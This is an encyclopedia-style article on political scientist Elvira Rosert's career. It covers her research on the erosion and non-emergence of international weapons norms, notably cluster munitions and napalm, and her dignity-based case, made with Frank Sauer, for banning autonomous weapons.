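# Elvira Rosert: career and work on international norms and autonomous weapons

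## Who is Elvira Rosert, and what path has the career taken?

Elvira Rosert is a political scientist who studies international norms, the shared standards of appropriate behaviour for states, whether or not a treaty records them. Examples include the ban on torture and the expectation that no state will use nuclear weapons. Most of her research is on how norms about weapons arise, why some never do, and what happens to those that do. Since May 2026 she has been Head of Strategy at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight, part of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a university of the German armed forces. For the nine years before that, according to the Metis Institute's *Curriculum Vitae*, she was junior professor of International Relations in Hamburg.

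### Frankfurt and the erosion of norms

Rosert studied at Goethe University Frankfurt and graduated in November 2006 with a Magistra Artium, a degree roughly equal to a master's. She wrote her final thesis with Sonja Schirmbeck, and the two turned it into an article for a German journal of international relations. In the article, *Zur Erosion internationaler Normen* ("On the Erosion of International Norms"), Rosert and Schirmbeck (2007) disputed their discipline's account of how norms develop over time.

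The usual account of how norms develop comes from the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who in 1998 described a cycle with three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs (people, organisations or states) campaign for a new norm. Two of their techniques, framing and grafting, matter in Rosert's later work. Framing is describing an issue so that certain features and values stand out, and grafting is attaching the proposed norm to one that states already accept. Once a critical mass of states has accepted the new norm, the rest follow in a cascade because they want to conform or look legitimate. In the last stage, states have internalised the norm and obey it almost without thinking.

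Rosert and Schirmbeck objected that this account stops there. Theorists described people as creating and contesting norms until the final stage, and then as merely following them. These theorists also assumed that norms only move forward. The article offered two counter-examples from the United States, the ban on torture and the nuclear taboo. A taboo here is a prohibition so strong that even arguing for an exception is unthinkable. Erosion means that an actor regains freedom to act in ways the norm had ruled out, which weakens the norm.

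The authors used public statements as evidence because they were more interested in belief in a norm than in breaches of it. They searched the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today* for the years 1995 to 2005 and followed references there to speeches, books and strategy papers. Out of more than 6,000 hits, they analysed about 400 newspaper articles and 100 other documents.

The torture taboo weakened first among journalists and ordinary citizens, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though these groups had been the loudest in condemning torture scandals during the 1990s. Officials meanwhile discussed harsher interrogation in secret memoranda and denied it in public. The public and secret debates came together only in 2004, when photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq appeared and the memoranda came to light. By 2005 opponents of torture were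 softening their position too. In a working group of twenty legal scholars at Harvard, only one professor doubted that the law should permit torture in extreme situations.

The pressure on the nuclear taboo came from parts of the military, the weapons laboratories and the Bush administration. They argued that the taboo was so strong that enemies knew the United States would never fire its huge Cold War warheads. Those warheads therefore no longer deterred anyone, they said, and the country needed smaller, more precise ones that a president might really use. Critics often replied that such a weapon could not destroy its target or would kill too many civilians. Rosert and Schirmbeck thought this a weak defence, since engineers might one day solve these technical problems and leave the critics without an argument.

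They used the two cases to develop the concept of the norm challenger, who attacks an accepted norm. They also conjectured a "domino effect of the unthinkables", in which one unimaginable event leads people to see other unimaginable things as open to discussion.

The article makes a good case that settled norms can come back into dispute, but its evidence on how far the two taboos had eroded is weaker. If a taboo consists in nobody questioning it, any serious debate counts as erosion by definition, yet the authors allowed that a taboo might come out of a debate stronger. They had no opinion polls on torture from before 2001, so they could not rule out that part of the American public had approved of it all along. They also chose prominent cases with accessible sources and did not claim that their findings applied generally. Rosert did not go on to find erosion everywhere. The Metis Institute's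 *Publications*, a list of Rosert's writings, includes a 2018 blog post whose title warns against speaking of an erosion of the chemical weapons norm in the case of Syria.

### Arms control, the United Nations and the doctorate

Rosert coordinated a programme at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO) from August to November 2007. She then held two overlapping research posts in Frankfurt, at Goethe University from January 2008 to July 2015 and at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) from May 2008 to February 2017.

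At the university she worked for Tanja Brühl, who held the chair of International Institutions and Peace Processes. Brühl's team won a Hesse state teaching prize in 2009. Brühl and Rosert later wrote *Die UNO und Global Governance* (2014), a textbook of more than 400 pages on the United Nations and its role in governing cross-border problems. Rosert has continued to teach and comment publicly on the UN since then.

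Rosert began writing about arms control at PRIF. Rosert's first article on the subject, written with Una Becker and Harald Müller and published in 2008, was about arms control in the twenty-first century. In 2011, Müller and Rosert contributed a chapter on arms control and disarmament to a handbook on peace. Rosert and three PRIF colleagues then wrote a chapter on arms control norms and technology for a 2013 book, edited by Müller and Carmen Wunderlich, about how norms change in multilateral arms control.

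Rosert's own research focused on humanitarian arms control, which restricts weapons because of the suffering they cause, whereas arms control in the Cold War sense is about the military balance between states. Humanitarian arms control draws on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, and in particular on the principle of distinction, which allows attacks on military targets but never on civilians. Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, are hard to use in keeping with that rule. Rosert saw drawbacks as well as merits in IHL, and the subtitle of a short 2010 PRIF paper, "The Illusion of Humane War", refers to both.

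Rosert's doctoral project compared prohibitions of particular weapons. From March to September 2011, Rosert researched the bans on cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and landmines at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, according to IFSH, Rosert's later employer in Hamburg. Goethe University awarded the doctorate with the highest grade in July 2016, for a dissertation on why a norm against cluster munitions took so long to emerge. The book version came out in 2019.

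After her doctorate, Rosert stayed at PRIF for some months in a research group on conflict and normative change. From February to April 2017 she worked at a chair of public and international law at the University of Giessen. Much of her later writing on weapons also deals with law, in particular with what exactly a treaty should say.

### Hamburg and autonomous weapons

In May 2017 Rosert became a junior professor, a post for scholars who do not yet hold a full chair. Rosert held the post jointly at the University of Hamburg and the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) until April 2026.

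Rosert's new subject in these years was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, notes that states have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty to which states add protocols restricting particular weapons. Rosert already knew the treaty from studying how its negotiators dealt with napalm and cluster munitions.

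Officials and political foundations wanted advice on regulating autonomous weapons early on. The first related entry in *Outreach*, the University of Hamburg's dated list of Rosert's talks and media work, is a January 2017 workshop in Berlin on what Germany could do about regulating military robotics. A year later, Rosert and Niklas Schörnig of PRIF briefed the Foreign Office on ways to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2018, she spoke about the options under international law at the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats.

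For much of her later Hamburg period, Rosert was a visiting professor elsewhere, at Freie Universität Berlin from October 2022 to March 2024 and at Dresden University of Technology from April 2024 to July 2025. A research stay at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, planned for 2020, did not take place because of the pandemic. From 2021 to 2024 she was co-speaker of the International Relations section of the German Political Science Association, according to the Metis Institute's *Dr. Elvira Rosert*.

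### The collaboration with Frank Sauer

Rosert's best-known work on autonomous weapons is with Frank Sauer. The Metis Institute's *PD Dr. Frank Sauer* describes Sauer as a scholar of technology and security who works mainly on nuclear weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence and robotics. Like Rosert, Sauer studied and earned a doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt. Sauer also wrote *Atomic Anxiety*, a book on why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Its subject is close to that of the 2007 article, and Rosert reviewed the book in 2016. An earlier link between the two was Sonja Schirmbeck, who co-wrote Rosert's thesis and published with Sauer in 2005 and 2007.

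Sauer worked on autonomous weapons before Rosert did. His *List of Publications* at the Metis Institute includes a report on the CCW expert meeting of May 2014 and a 2016 article calling for a ban. Rosert brought the history of earlier weapons bans and the theory of how such bans come about. Sauer is also an insider in the politics that he and Rosert study. *Frank Sauer*, an author page of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes him as a leading member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the founding organisations of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Rosert and Sauer criticise its strategy.

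In their first joint article, published in 2019, they argued that the case against autonomous weapons should rest above all on human dignity. In the second, they compared the campaign against these weapons with earlier campaigns against other weapons. It appeared in *Contemporary Security Policy*, online in 2020 and in print in 2021, and won the journal's Bernard Brodie Prize for 2022. The journal awards this prize each year to an outstanding article from its previous volume, so the competition was limited to one journal but included work on security well beyond arms control.

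The two also write for newspapers. At the end of December 2022 they published a piece in *Die Zeit* whose title urged readers to think about the war in Ukraine from its end. In July 2023, after the United States had decided to send Ukraine cluster munitions, the subject of Rosert's doctorate, they wrote about the dilemma in the Berlin daily *taz* and gave an interview on it to an international law blog.

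Rosert and Sauer's most recent joint piece is a guest commentary on artificial intelligence in universities, published with Eva Herschinger in January 2026. According to taz's summary, they argue that universities can deal with AI only by redesigning learning and examinations from the ground up. They propose four ideas for doing so. Herschinger had earlier written with Sauer on the theory of norms.

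### Public work and the move to Metis

On *Elvira Rosert*, her personal page at the University of Hamburg, Rosert writes that "the purpose of science is to foster social progress" and calls international norms "a promise of a better world". A 2019 article defended the same outlook, arguing that scholars of international relations can be both professional and useful in practice. In January 2021 Rosert was one of fourteen authors, among them virologists and economists, who proposed the strategy later known as No-Covid, which aimed to push infections close to zero instead of living with a moderate level. Over the following months she argued for it on television, in podcasts and before Green members of seven state parliaments. This work was outside arms control but still concerned rules and why people follow them, and in 2023 she published a journal article on international norms and the pandemic.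 Her writing on Ukraine was closer to her field. Four days after the Russian invasion of February 2022, she wrote in *taz* about "Uniting for Peace", the procedure by which the UN General Assembly can act when a veto blocks the Security Council. That spring she also wrote for IFSH, the United Nations Association of Germany and others about what the UN could still do.

The move to Munich in May 2026 took Rosert closer to government. The Metis Institute does research and advises the policy department of the Federal Ministry of Defence, and runs a strategic foresight network for one of the department's units. Carlo Masala directs the institute, Rosert is in charge of strategy, Sauer of research and Konstantinos Tsetsos of foresight. Rosert had already advised both the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry on arms control, so the move was less of a break than it may seem for someone who had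 spent most of her career on restraints on weapons. Her interests had also been widening. In October 2025 she wrote an essay on resilience as a guiding principle for dealing with Russia, and the institute now says she is more broadly concerned with the conditions under which prevention, resilience and foresight can work when resources are short and the future is uncertain.

Rosert's publication list of June 2026, about a month into the new post, includes no papers from the institute's series, Metis Studies. Sauer has written for the series since its first issue in February 2018.

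## Why do some international norms never emerge?

In her doctoral research, Rosert examined why states did not agree to ban cluster munitions until 2008. When states began to negotiate the CCW in 1978, some delegations considered cluster munitions especially inhumane, along with napalm and landmines, but the treaty adopted in 1980 had no rule on cluster munitions. In *Die Nicht-Entstehung internationaler Normen* ("The Non-Emergence of International Norms"), Rosert (2019) attributed the delay to the success of other norms. Her summary on Universität Hamburg's research projects page (*Forschungsprojekte*) describes the ban as a "victim" first of the emerging norm against napalm and then of the one against landmines.

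### Studying something that did not happen

Scholars of norms have mostly studied successes. A successful campaign leaves behind a treaty, a negotiating record and people who can explain how they won, whereas a norm that never emerged may leave almost no evidence. The number of possible norms that do not exist is also unlimited, but Rosert uses "non-emergence" only for cases in which people know of the problem a norm would address and still no norm follows.

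Neglecting failures also weakens the explanations of success. Researchers who study only successful bans will find energetic norm entrepreneurs and persuasive framing behind them, but cannot tell whether failed campaigns had the same advantages. Even when researchers find a failure, its cause is hard to isolate. The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald faced a similar problem in explaining why no state had used nuclear weapons since 1945. She pointed out in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that the absence of nuclear war coincided with a divided Europe, two dominant powers and no conventional war between the major powers. Rosert addressed the difficulty by comparing a failure with a success that resembled it as closely as possible.

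### How one norm can hold back another

Rosert took the idea of permissive effects from Tannenwald's article. Norms restrain behaviour and also shape the categories in which people think. The nuclear taboo helped define a class of unacceptable "weapons of mass destruction", and "conventional" weapons came to look legitimate by contrast. Tannenwald called this side effect permissive because a norm against one practice can shield other practices from criticism. In Vietnam, the United States used no nuclear weapons but dropped conventional bombs equivalent in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

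Rosert used this side effect to explain why some norms fail to emerge. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a project page of PRIF (HSFK in German), refers to two mechanisms, while Rosert's Hamburg summary distinguishes three dimensions. A permissive effect is attentional when concern about one problem leads people to overlook others. It is constitutive when the stigma on one practice makes another acceptable, and regulative when giving up one practice makes another possible.

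Landmines can illustrate all three. In the early 1990s there was talk of a joint campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, but the ban that followed covered only mines. A campaign about mines takes up journalists' and diplomats' time. It may also make cluster munitions look better by comparison, since a mine is designed to be set off by its victim, whereas a bomblet is set off that way only if it has failed to explode on impact. And an army that has given up mines can scatter bomblets instead. Attention and acceptability most directly affect whether a second norm emerges, while the regulative dimension concerns what armies do.

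Rosert tested the theory through process tracing, which means working out what one should observe at each step if the theory were true and then looking for it in the historical record. She combined this with content analysis, sorting statements into categories and counting them. She used several thousand newspaper articles and verbatim records of negotiations from January 1945 to May 2008, when states adopted the ban.

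### Napalm and cluster munitions

Rosert also compared cluster munitions with napalm in an English article, *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (2018). She asked why the treaty of 1980 included a protocol on incendiary weapons, such as napalm, but none on cluster munitions. Both weapons caused terrible injuries and killed civilians as well as soldiers, the United States used both on a large scale in Vietnam, and both were discussed at the same conferences. The protocol on incendiary weapons was a limited success, because it protects civilians but still allows armies to use napalm against soldiers.

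Rosert's explanation was salience, the amount of attention an issue receives. Rosert argued that attention often comes before a campaign and helps determine whether there will be one, whereas other scholars had treated it mainly as something campaigners create. Journalists take up an issue because events keep producing news about it. Past a certain threshold, attention attracts more attention, and an issue that was once prominent is easier to revive.

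In Rosert's model, attention then affects four other things. Norm entrepreneurs are more likely to hear of a prominent problem and to think it worth their resources. Prominence also makes it easier to mobilise the public and to put governments under social pressure by shaming them. Framing depends on attention too, since even a moving description of a weapon has no effect if nobody notices it.

Rosert coded 3,138 documents from 1945 to 1980. Of these, 2,887 were articles from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, and 251 were records of meetings at the UN General Assembly, the CCW conference and conferences held under the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The counts below come from *Salience and the emergence of international norms*.

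| Coded passages, 1945–1980 | Napalm | Cluster munitions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the two newspapers | 3,245 | 445 | 7.3 |
| Protests and other mobilising events | 690 | 49 | 14 |
| Public blaming and shaming | 734 | 89 | 8.2 |
| Attention in all diplomatic meetings | 774 | 130 | 6.0 |
| Attention in the UN General Assembly alone | 288 | 14 | 20.6 |

Rosert also looked at the order of events, because the ratios could not establish cause. During the Korean War, daily UN communiqués mentioned napalm in passing as one of the weapons in use. Such reports appeared for a year before anyone in the two newspapers blamed a user of napalm, and for almost two years before the first protests. Then, in March 1952, the *Guardian* described in detail a person whom napalm had struck. Churches, civic groups and letter writers condemned the weapon within weeks. In Rosert's reading, people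 were shocked because they had been seeing the word every day without knowing what it meant. Attention did come before protest, as the theory predicts, but it led to protest only after a vivid description of what napalm did.

Napalm returned to the news in the 1960s. The philosopher Bertrand Russell attacked its use in Vietnam in a letter to the *New York Times* in 1963, and in April 1965 the papers first mentioned it in connection with an anti-war demonstration. From 1967 to 1970, more of their reports on napalm concerned protests than the fighting. By then protesters were creating much of the attention. Rosert accepted that media attention and protest influence each other but left the effect of protest on coverage out of the analysis.

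Cluster munitions never gained public attention in the same way. The two newspapers did not mention them in any report on an anti-war demonstration, although a few articles covered protests against Honeywell, a manufacturer. Coverage peaked in 1978, when it emerged that Israel had used American cluster munitions against civilian targets in Lebanon, and exceeded coverage of napalm that year. The CCW negotiations opened the same year, so their outcome cannot have depended on what was in the news at the time. Rosert argued that a single scandal, with no further events to sustain it, was not enough to establish the issue. Napalm, by contrast, had been familiar to readers since the Korean War.

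Critics also described the two weapons differently. They associated both with death, injury and indiscriminate harm, but they linked napalm to fire 430 times and to fear 78 times, and cluster munitions to fear only twice. Their most common terms for cluster munitions were "anti-personnel" and "fragments", which convey little to a lay reader. Rosert's conclusion that framing and salience work together is reasonable, but it means that the comparison cannot show what effect attention would have had if both weapons had been equally easy to picture.

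The search terms are also a problem. Napalm had one memorable name, whereas cluster munitions had several. Rosert searched the newspapers for four of these, including "cluster bomb" and "fragmentation bomb". The sample would have missed articles that used only the term "anti-personnel bomb", so the true gap may be smaller than sevenfold. Still, the lack of a settled name is a sign that the weapon had not become a public issue.

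### From the newspapers to the negotiations

Attention also influenced which weapons the norm entrepreneurs took up. In 1956, after the Korean War, the ICRC proposed to prohibit incendiary and delayed-action weapons, but not cluster munitions. It added cluster munitions to its agenda only after they had gained some notice during the Vietnam War. The UN Secretaries-General followed public opinion more closely. U Thant called for restrictions on napalm in 1970, and a 1972 report under his successor, Kurt Waldheim, dealt only with napalm and other incendiary weapons. All eight UN resolutions on the subject between 1968 and 1977 mentioned incendiary weapons, but only the last two mentioned cluster munitions.

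The early rounds of negotiation took place under the ICRC. Seven states led by Sweden wanted to ban both napalm and cluster munitions. At the first session, in Lucerne in 1974, delegates gave napalm almost six times as much attention as cluster munitions. The following year the ratio fell to 2.6. But the proposal on cluster munitions met resistance, and at Lugano in 1976 the delegates turned to weapons they were more likely to agree on. By the time of the CCW's preparatory conference, only Mexico was still asking for a ban on cluster munitions. No draft on them reached the main conference, where delegates were busy settling the remaining details of the other protocols.

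The push to restrict napalm continued even though the protests had died down. Delegates kept referring to public revulsion and to the UN resolutions, and in the last days of the conference the United States dropped its opposition. The Soviet Union, which had made its consent depend on the American position, then agreed as well.

These negotiations provide the article's best evidence that one norm held back another, but the evidence is mixed. In 1975 attention to both weapons rose, and it rose faster for cluster munitions. Criticism of the Vietnam War had also spilled over to both weapons, though much more to napalm. In 1975, at least, napalm was not crowding out cluster munitions; it did so later, when delegates were short of time and had to choose. Rosert shows convincingly that cluster munitions suffered from a lack of attention, but it is less clear that they would have received more if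 napalm had not existed.

### Were cluster munitions too useful to ban?

Rosert rejected the simpler explanation that states give up only the weapons they no longer need. She noted that states restricted napalm even though the United States had used it heavily in Vietnam and opponents of the protocol had brought studies to the negotiations showing how effective it was.

This refutes the claim that napalm was obsolete, but not a milder version of the objection. The protocol left armies free to use napalm against soldiers, so it may not have restricted them much. Rosert showed that governments valued both weapons, but she did not measure which they valued more. If they cared more about cluster munitions, that would explain both the resistance to the proposal and Sweden's decision to stop pushing it.

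The political scientist Margarita Petrova, whom Rosert cites, argues that military usefulness is a matter of judgement that campaigners can contest and change, rather than a fixed fact. Her example, in a 2016 article, is the United Kingdom, which first obstructed a ban on cluster munitions and later championed it. This fits well with Rosert's account. In the 1970s hardly anyone outside the conferences was talking about cluster munitions, so governments faced little pressure to justify keeping them.

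### Why the ban succeeded in 2008

A second English article by Rosert, in the *European Journal of International Relations* in 2019, covers both the failure and the later success. Its title, as listed by the Metis Institute, describes norm emergence as "agenda diffusion". An agenda here is a ranking of issues by importance, and diffusion is the spread of an issue from one agenda to another, for example from campaigners to governments. The ICRC and a few states put cluster munitions on the diplomatic agenda in the 1970s, but the issue had no firm place on the public agenda and soon dropped off the diplomatic one.

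The ban on cluster munitions came only after Israel's war in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, which left large numbers of unexploded bomblets in the south of the country. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats southern Lebanon and a CCW review conference as part of the run-up to the Oslo Process, the negotiations that produced the ban. Vlaskamp (2010) explains in *The Role of the European Union* that these negotiations began as a reaction to the failure to add a protocol on cluster munitions to the CCW.

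The 1978 scandal had also been in Lebanon, and nothing had come of it. The big difference in 2006 was that the 1997 landmine ban had shown campaigners and sympathetic governments how to proceed. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions*, the Oslo Process followed the same model, with close cooperation between leading states, the ICRC and a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and a focus on the "unacceptable harm" that the weapons cause. The landmine norm had diverted attention from cluster munitions in the 1990s but later served as the template for banning them, so permissive effects can evidently be temporary.

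The choice of forum probably also mattered. Rosert could rule it out as an explanation for the 1980 outcome, because the same conferences considered both napalm and cluster munitions. But by 2008 the supporters of a ban had left the CCW, which decides by consensus, and could go ahead without the major military powers.

### From one ban to a theory of norm effects

In *Effects of international norms*, Rosert (2024) later placed permissive effects in a general scheme of two intended effects, prohibitive and obligative, and two corresponding unintended ones, permissive and omissive. A prohibition may make some other practice acceptable, as with napalm. An obligation may lead people to neglect something else, as when a duty to clear landmines could draw money away from clearing other explosives.

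In another project, Rosert applies the theory to soldiers. Early bans, such as the one on poison gas, rested on the IHL rule against causing unnecessary suffering, which protects combatants. Recent bans mostly protect civilians, and the ban on blinding lasers is the only exception in the past few decades. Rosert treats the decline of the older rule as a case of norm erosion, and the project's subtitle also mentions permissive effects. The principle of distinction would also have such an effect if concern for civilians has made the suffering of soldiers easier to accept.

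With Caroline Fehl, Rosert has extended the work to relations between norms in general. Their 2020 paper *It's Complicated* proposed a framework for studying these relations and interactions. In 2025 they surveyed the subject in a chapter for an Oxford handbook on norms research and, with Carla Winston, edited the section containing it. This extension makes sense after the cluster-munitions research, in which the same norm was first an obstacle and later a model.

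### The ban under strain

When the United States decided in July 2023 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, neither country was a party to the treaty banning them. Rosert wrote on Twitter that the transfer violated an international norm even if it was not illegal. The title of the interview that she and Sauer gave at the time, "Beyond Black and White", refers to "normative ambiguities".

Will Wright, a researcher at the Ruhr University Bochum, disagreed that a norm had been at stake. Wright (2023) argued that a norm reflects what people think they ought to do, and that states that refuse to join a treaty clearly do not think they are bound to do what it requires. The convention had 111 members, compared with 193 for the ban on chemical weapons, and the three countries most involved in the debate had not joined it. Wright also cited a German officer who considered cluster munitions morally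 acceptable against armoured vehicles away from towns. In Wright's view, law that goes too far beyond what armed forces accept could weaken the rest of IHL.

Taken strictly, Wright's argument implies that no state can violate a norm it rejects, which is hard to reconcile with how governments criticise one another. Rosert had earlier read the heavy criticism of later napalm attacks as a sign that the norm against napalm was robust. The American decision also drew criticism, though some of it was indirect. But Wright is right that the norm against cluster munitions is weaker than the treaty. The reverse is true of napalm, which provokes strong public revulsion despite a weak legal rule. In a survey described in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, respondents found cluster munitions more acceptable than weapons of mass destruction but less acceptable than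 conventional strikes.

The membership figures also bear on the theory of norm cascades, in which Finnemore and Sikkink put the critical mass at about a third of all states. The convention passed that mark long ago, but the United States and Russia remain outside. In one of her Hamburg projects, Rosert set out to test the claim on several hundred norms and to find out whether it matters which states join as well as how many.

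Lithuania withdrew from the cluster-munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Later that year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and the last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. All five countries border Russia, and their governments justified the step by the military threat. Petrova's point about usefulness applies here in reverse, because a government persuaded by campaigners that it does not need a weapon can change its mind when there is a war nearby.

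## How did research on inhumane weapons lead to autonomous weapons and the argument from human dignity?

New technology, like war, can unsettle a norm about weapons. Rosert worked on that question four years before her first paper on autonomous weapons, as first-named author of a 2013 chapter on arms control norms and technology, written with Una Becker-Jakob, Giorgio Franceschini and Annette Schaper. The chapter appeared in *Norm Dynamics in Multilateral Arms Control* (2013), which, according to University of Georgia Press, covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, small arms, landmines and cluster munitions, a list that does not include autonomous weapons.

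The book's findings are still relevant to autonomous weapons. At its launch in Vienna, co-editor Harald Müller explained that technical advances change the premises on which states first established a norm. VCDNP's *Norm Dynamics in Multilateral Arms Control* (2013), a report of the event by the disarmament centre that hosted it, lists three consequences. New technology can create threats, including ways to get round a treaty. It can also provide new ways to check that states comply, and it can widen the gap, at least temporarily, between states that have it and states that do not.

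Better machines can undermine a norm that rests on what current machines cannot do. Rosert and Schirmbeck had raised the same worry in 2007 about technical objections to new nuclear warheads.

In the PRIF policy paper *How to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert (2017) joined the calls for a ban and proposed a new principle of IHL that would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over lethal weapons. Meaningful human control means that people retain real authority over which targets a weapon selects and attacks. The paper responded to moral and legal worries about how far armies may use robots at all, whether robots could comply with IHL, and who would answer for what they did. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, later recommended the proposal to campaigners. Between these two papers, Rosert and Sauer asked which of these worries should be the main argument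 against the weapons.

### A charge carried over from landmines

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots relied mainly on the charge that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate. Under international humanitarian law, a weapon may count as indiscriminate if soldiers cannot aim it at a specific military target, if its effects spread beyond the target, or if armies could aim it but typically do not. Campaigners against landmines had used the same charge to win the first complete ban on a conventional weapon. Campaigners against cluster munitions then compared unexploded bomblets to mines.

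In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*, Rosert and Sauer found the same charge in the statements of most major opponents of autonomous weapons. When Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2011, its main question was whether such weapons were "inherently indiscriminate". In 2019 the campaign's website still warned of "tragic mistakes" that would shift the burden of war further onto civilians.

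The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out three good reasons for the worry, which Noel Sharkey had given in 2012. Sensors could detect people but could not reliably tell active soldiers from civilians, or from soldiers who were wounded or had surrendered. Nobody had a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. And machines lacked the understanding that lets a person see that insurgents are burying their dead, or that children have been forced to carry rifles.

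Rosert and Sauer agreed with this assessment and shared the concern for civilians, but doubted that it should come first. A landmine will always explode regardless of who steps on it, whereas an autonomous weapon's errors depend on sensors and software that engineers keep improving. In 2020 they drew a general lesson for the theory of norms: scholars had asked whether a framing suits its audience and existing norms, but hardly ever whether it suits the issue.

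### Why they put dignity first

In 2019, Rosert and Sauer argued that objecting to autonomous weapons because they cannot tell civilians from combatants works only as long as that remains true. They considered it unlikely but not impossible that the weapons would gain this ability. Opponents of a ban were already pointing to this possibility, which drew campaigners into "rather pointless" debates about hypothetical machines.

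The charge could also lead to a weak treaty well before the technology improved. If harm to civilians is the only problem, states can solve it by using the weapons only where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas or inside a "kill box" marked out in advance. Campaigners would then get restrictions on use instead of a comprehensive ban.

Objecting to autonomous weapons only because they endanger civilians also poses a moral problem, because it suggests that armies may use them to kill soldiers. In the terms of Rosert's doctoral research, this would be a permissive effect. Rosert and Sauer rejected the implication because soldiers have human dignity too.

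Rosert and Sauer based their account of dignity mainly on human rights documents and the German constitution, which declares dignity inviolable and, as they read it, forbids treating people as objects or as means to an end. They argued that a machine that decides to kill treats people this way, because it has no conception of what it means to take a life and reduces the victim to "a data point". In their view, this applies to soldiers and civilians alike, however accurate the weapon is, so people must always make the decision to kill. They called delegating that decision *mala in se*, wrong in itself, a phrase they took from the philosopher Robert Sparrow.

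This reasoning combines two ideas that Sauer had helped to distinguish a year earlier, in a report for the Heinrich Böll Foundation that Sharkey summarises. The first is that the person who kills has a duty to make a considered judgement, because only human judgement of this kind can justify taking a life. The second is that victims have a right to appeal to the humanity of their enemy. A bomber crew that never sees the people below, for example, may fulfil the duty without giving them any chance to appeal.

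Rosert and Sauer did not claim to have invented the argument. The philosopher Peter Asaro had made dignity one ground for a prohibition in 2012, a position that Kahn (2022) labels "Prohibitionism". Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, had raised the argument at the Human Rights Council in 2013. Rosert and Sauer complained that dignity was too often treated as secondary, and that those who invoked it often had civilians or surrendering soldiers in mind. The campaigner Bonnie Docherty is an exception to the second complaint. Symons, in *Banning killer robots*, quotes her as warning that the weapons would reduce their targets to objects, "whether civilians or soldiers".

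### How good was their evidence?

Rosert and Sauer argued that diplomats neglected dignity. They cited the ten "possible guiding principles" that the CCW expert group drew up at a UN meeting in August 2018. By their count, five were legal in nature and none mentioned dignity. This supports their description of the talks but is weaker evidence about the campaign, because diplomats working under a treaty on IHL would probably use legal language whatever campaigners told them. The article supports its claims about the campaign with quotations. A count like the one Rosert had made for napalm and cluster munitions would have shown how much more the campaign stressed distinction than dignity.

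States did accept one reason for keeping people in charge that does not depend on how well a machine aims. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the CCW's members have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. This reason would still hold if the technology improved, which is what Rosert and Sauer wanted from the argument from dignity.

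The article also cites opinion polls. In the United States, 55 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons in 2013, and in Germany 71 per cent opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI in 2018. Campaigners can use such figures to tell a government that its voters are uneasy. The polls covered different countries and worded the question differently, so they do not show a trend. They also do not show why people object, since someone who expects robots to shoot the wrong people and someone who finds death by algorithm degrading would both answer "opposed".

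Rosert and Sauer nevertheless inferred that the public's reaction was mostly visceral and that an appeal to dignity would therefore catch on. Their 2020 article cites later polls in which people objected mainly because the weapons crossed a moral line. These polls are better evidence, but they don't show whether people would still object if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. A good survey would vary these features one at a time. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, at least separated how lethal a system is from how automated it is, and predicted that support would be lowest for fully autonomous lethal force.

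### Three objections and their replies

Rosert and Sauer anticipated the complaint that they were forcing a false choice between law and morality. They replied that the two are closely intertwined but the moral judgement comes first. Campaigners usually bring morality into the legal debate through the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL that invokes the principles of humanity and the public conscience. Rosert and Sauer thought this worth trying but feared it would start another legal dispute, since the clause is controversial. They also said they favoured using every valid argument, so they differ only in emphasis from Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who combine distinction, accountability and dignity in their case for human control.

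A blunter objection is that victims are equally dead whoever or whatever killed them. Rosert and Sauer answered that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary and denies the victim recognition as a human being. They also argued that a society that kills this way risks losing touch with humanitarian and democratic norms. Democracies have already distanced themselves from the political and financial burdens of their wars, and with autonomous weapons no soldier would bear the moral burden either.

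Only the second answer would persuade someone who does not already accept the premise. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, points out that asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally to a combatant whether a machine or a human does the killing. They also ask whether the usual worries apply equally to human-guided long-distance weapons. The answer about society avoids this difficulty, but it is a prediction about consequences that evidence could prove wrong. The dignity argument therefore depends on consequences at an important point, although it was supposed to be independent of them.

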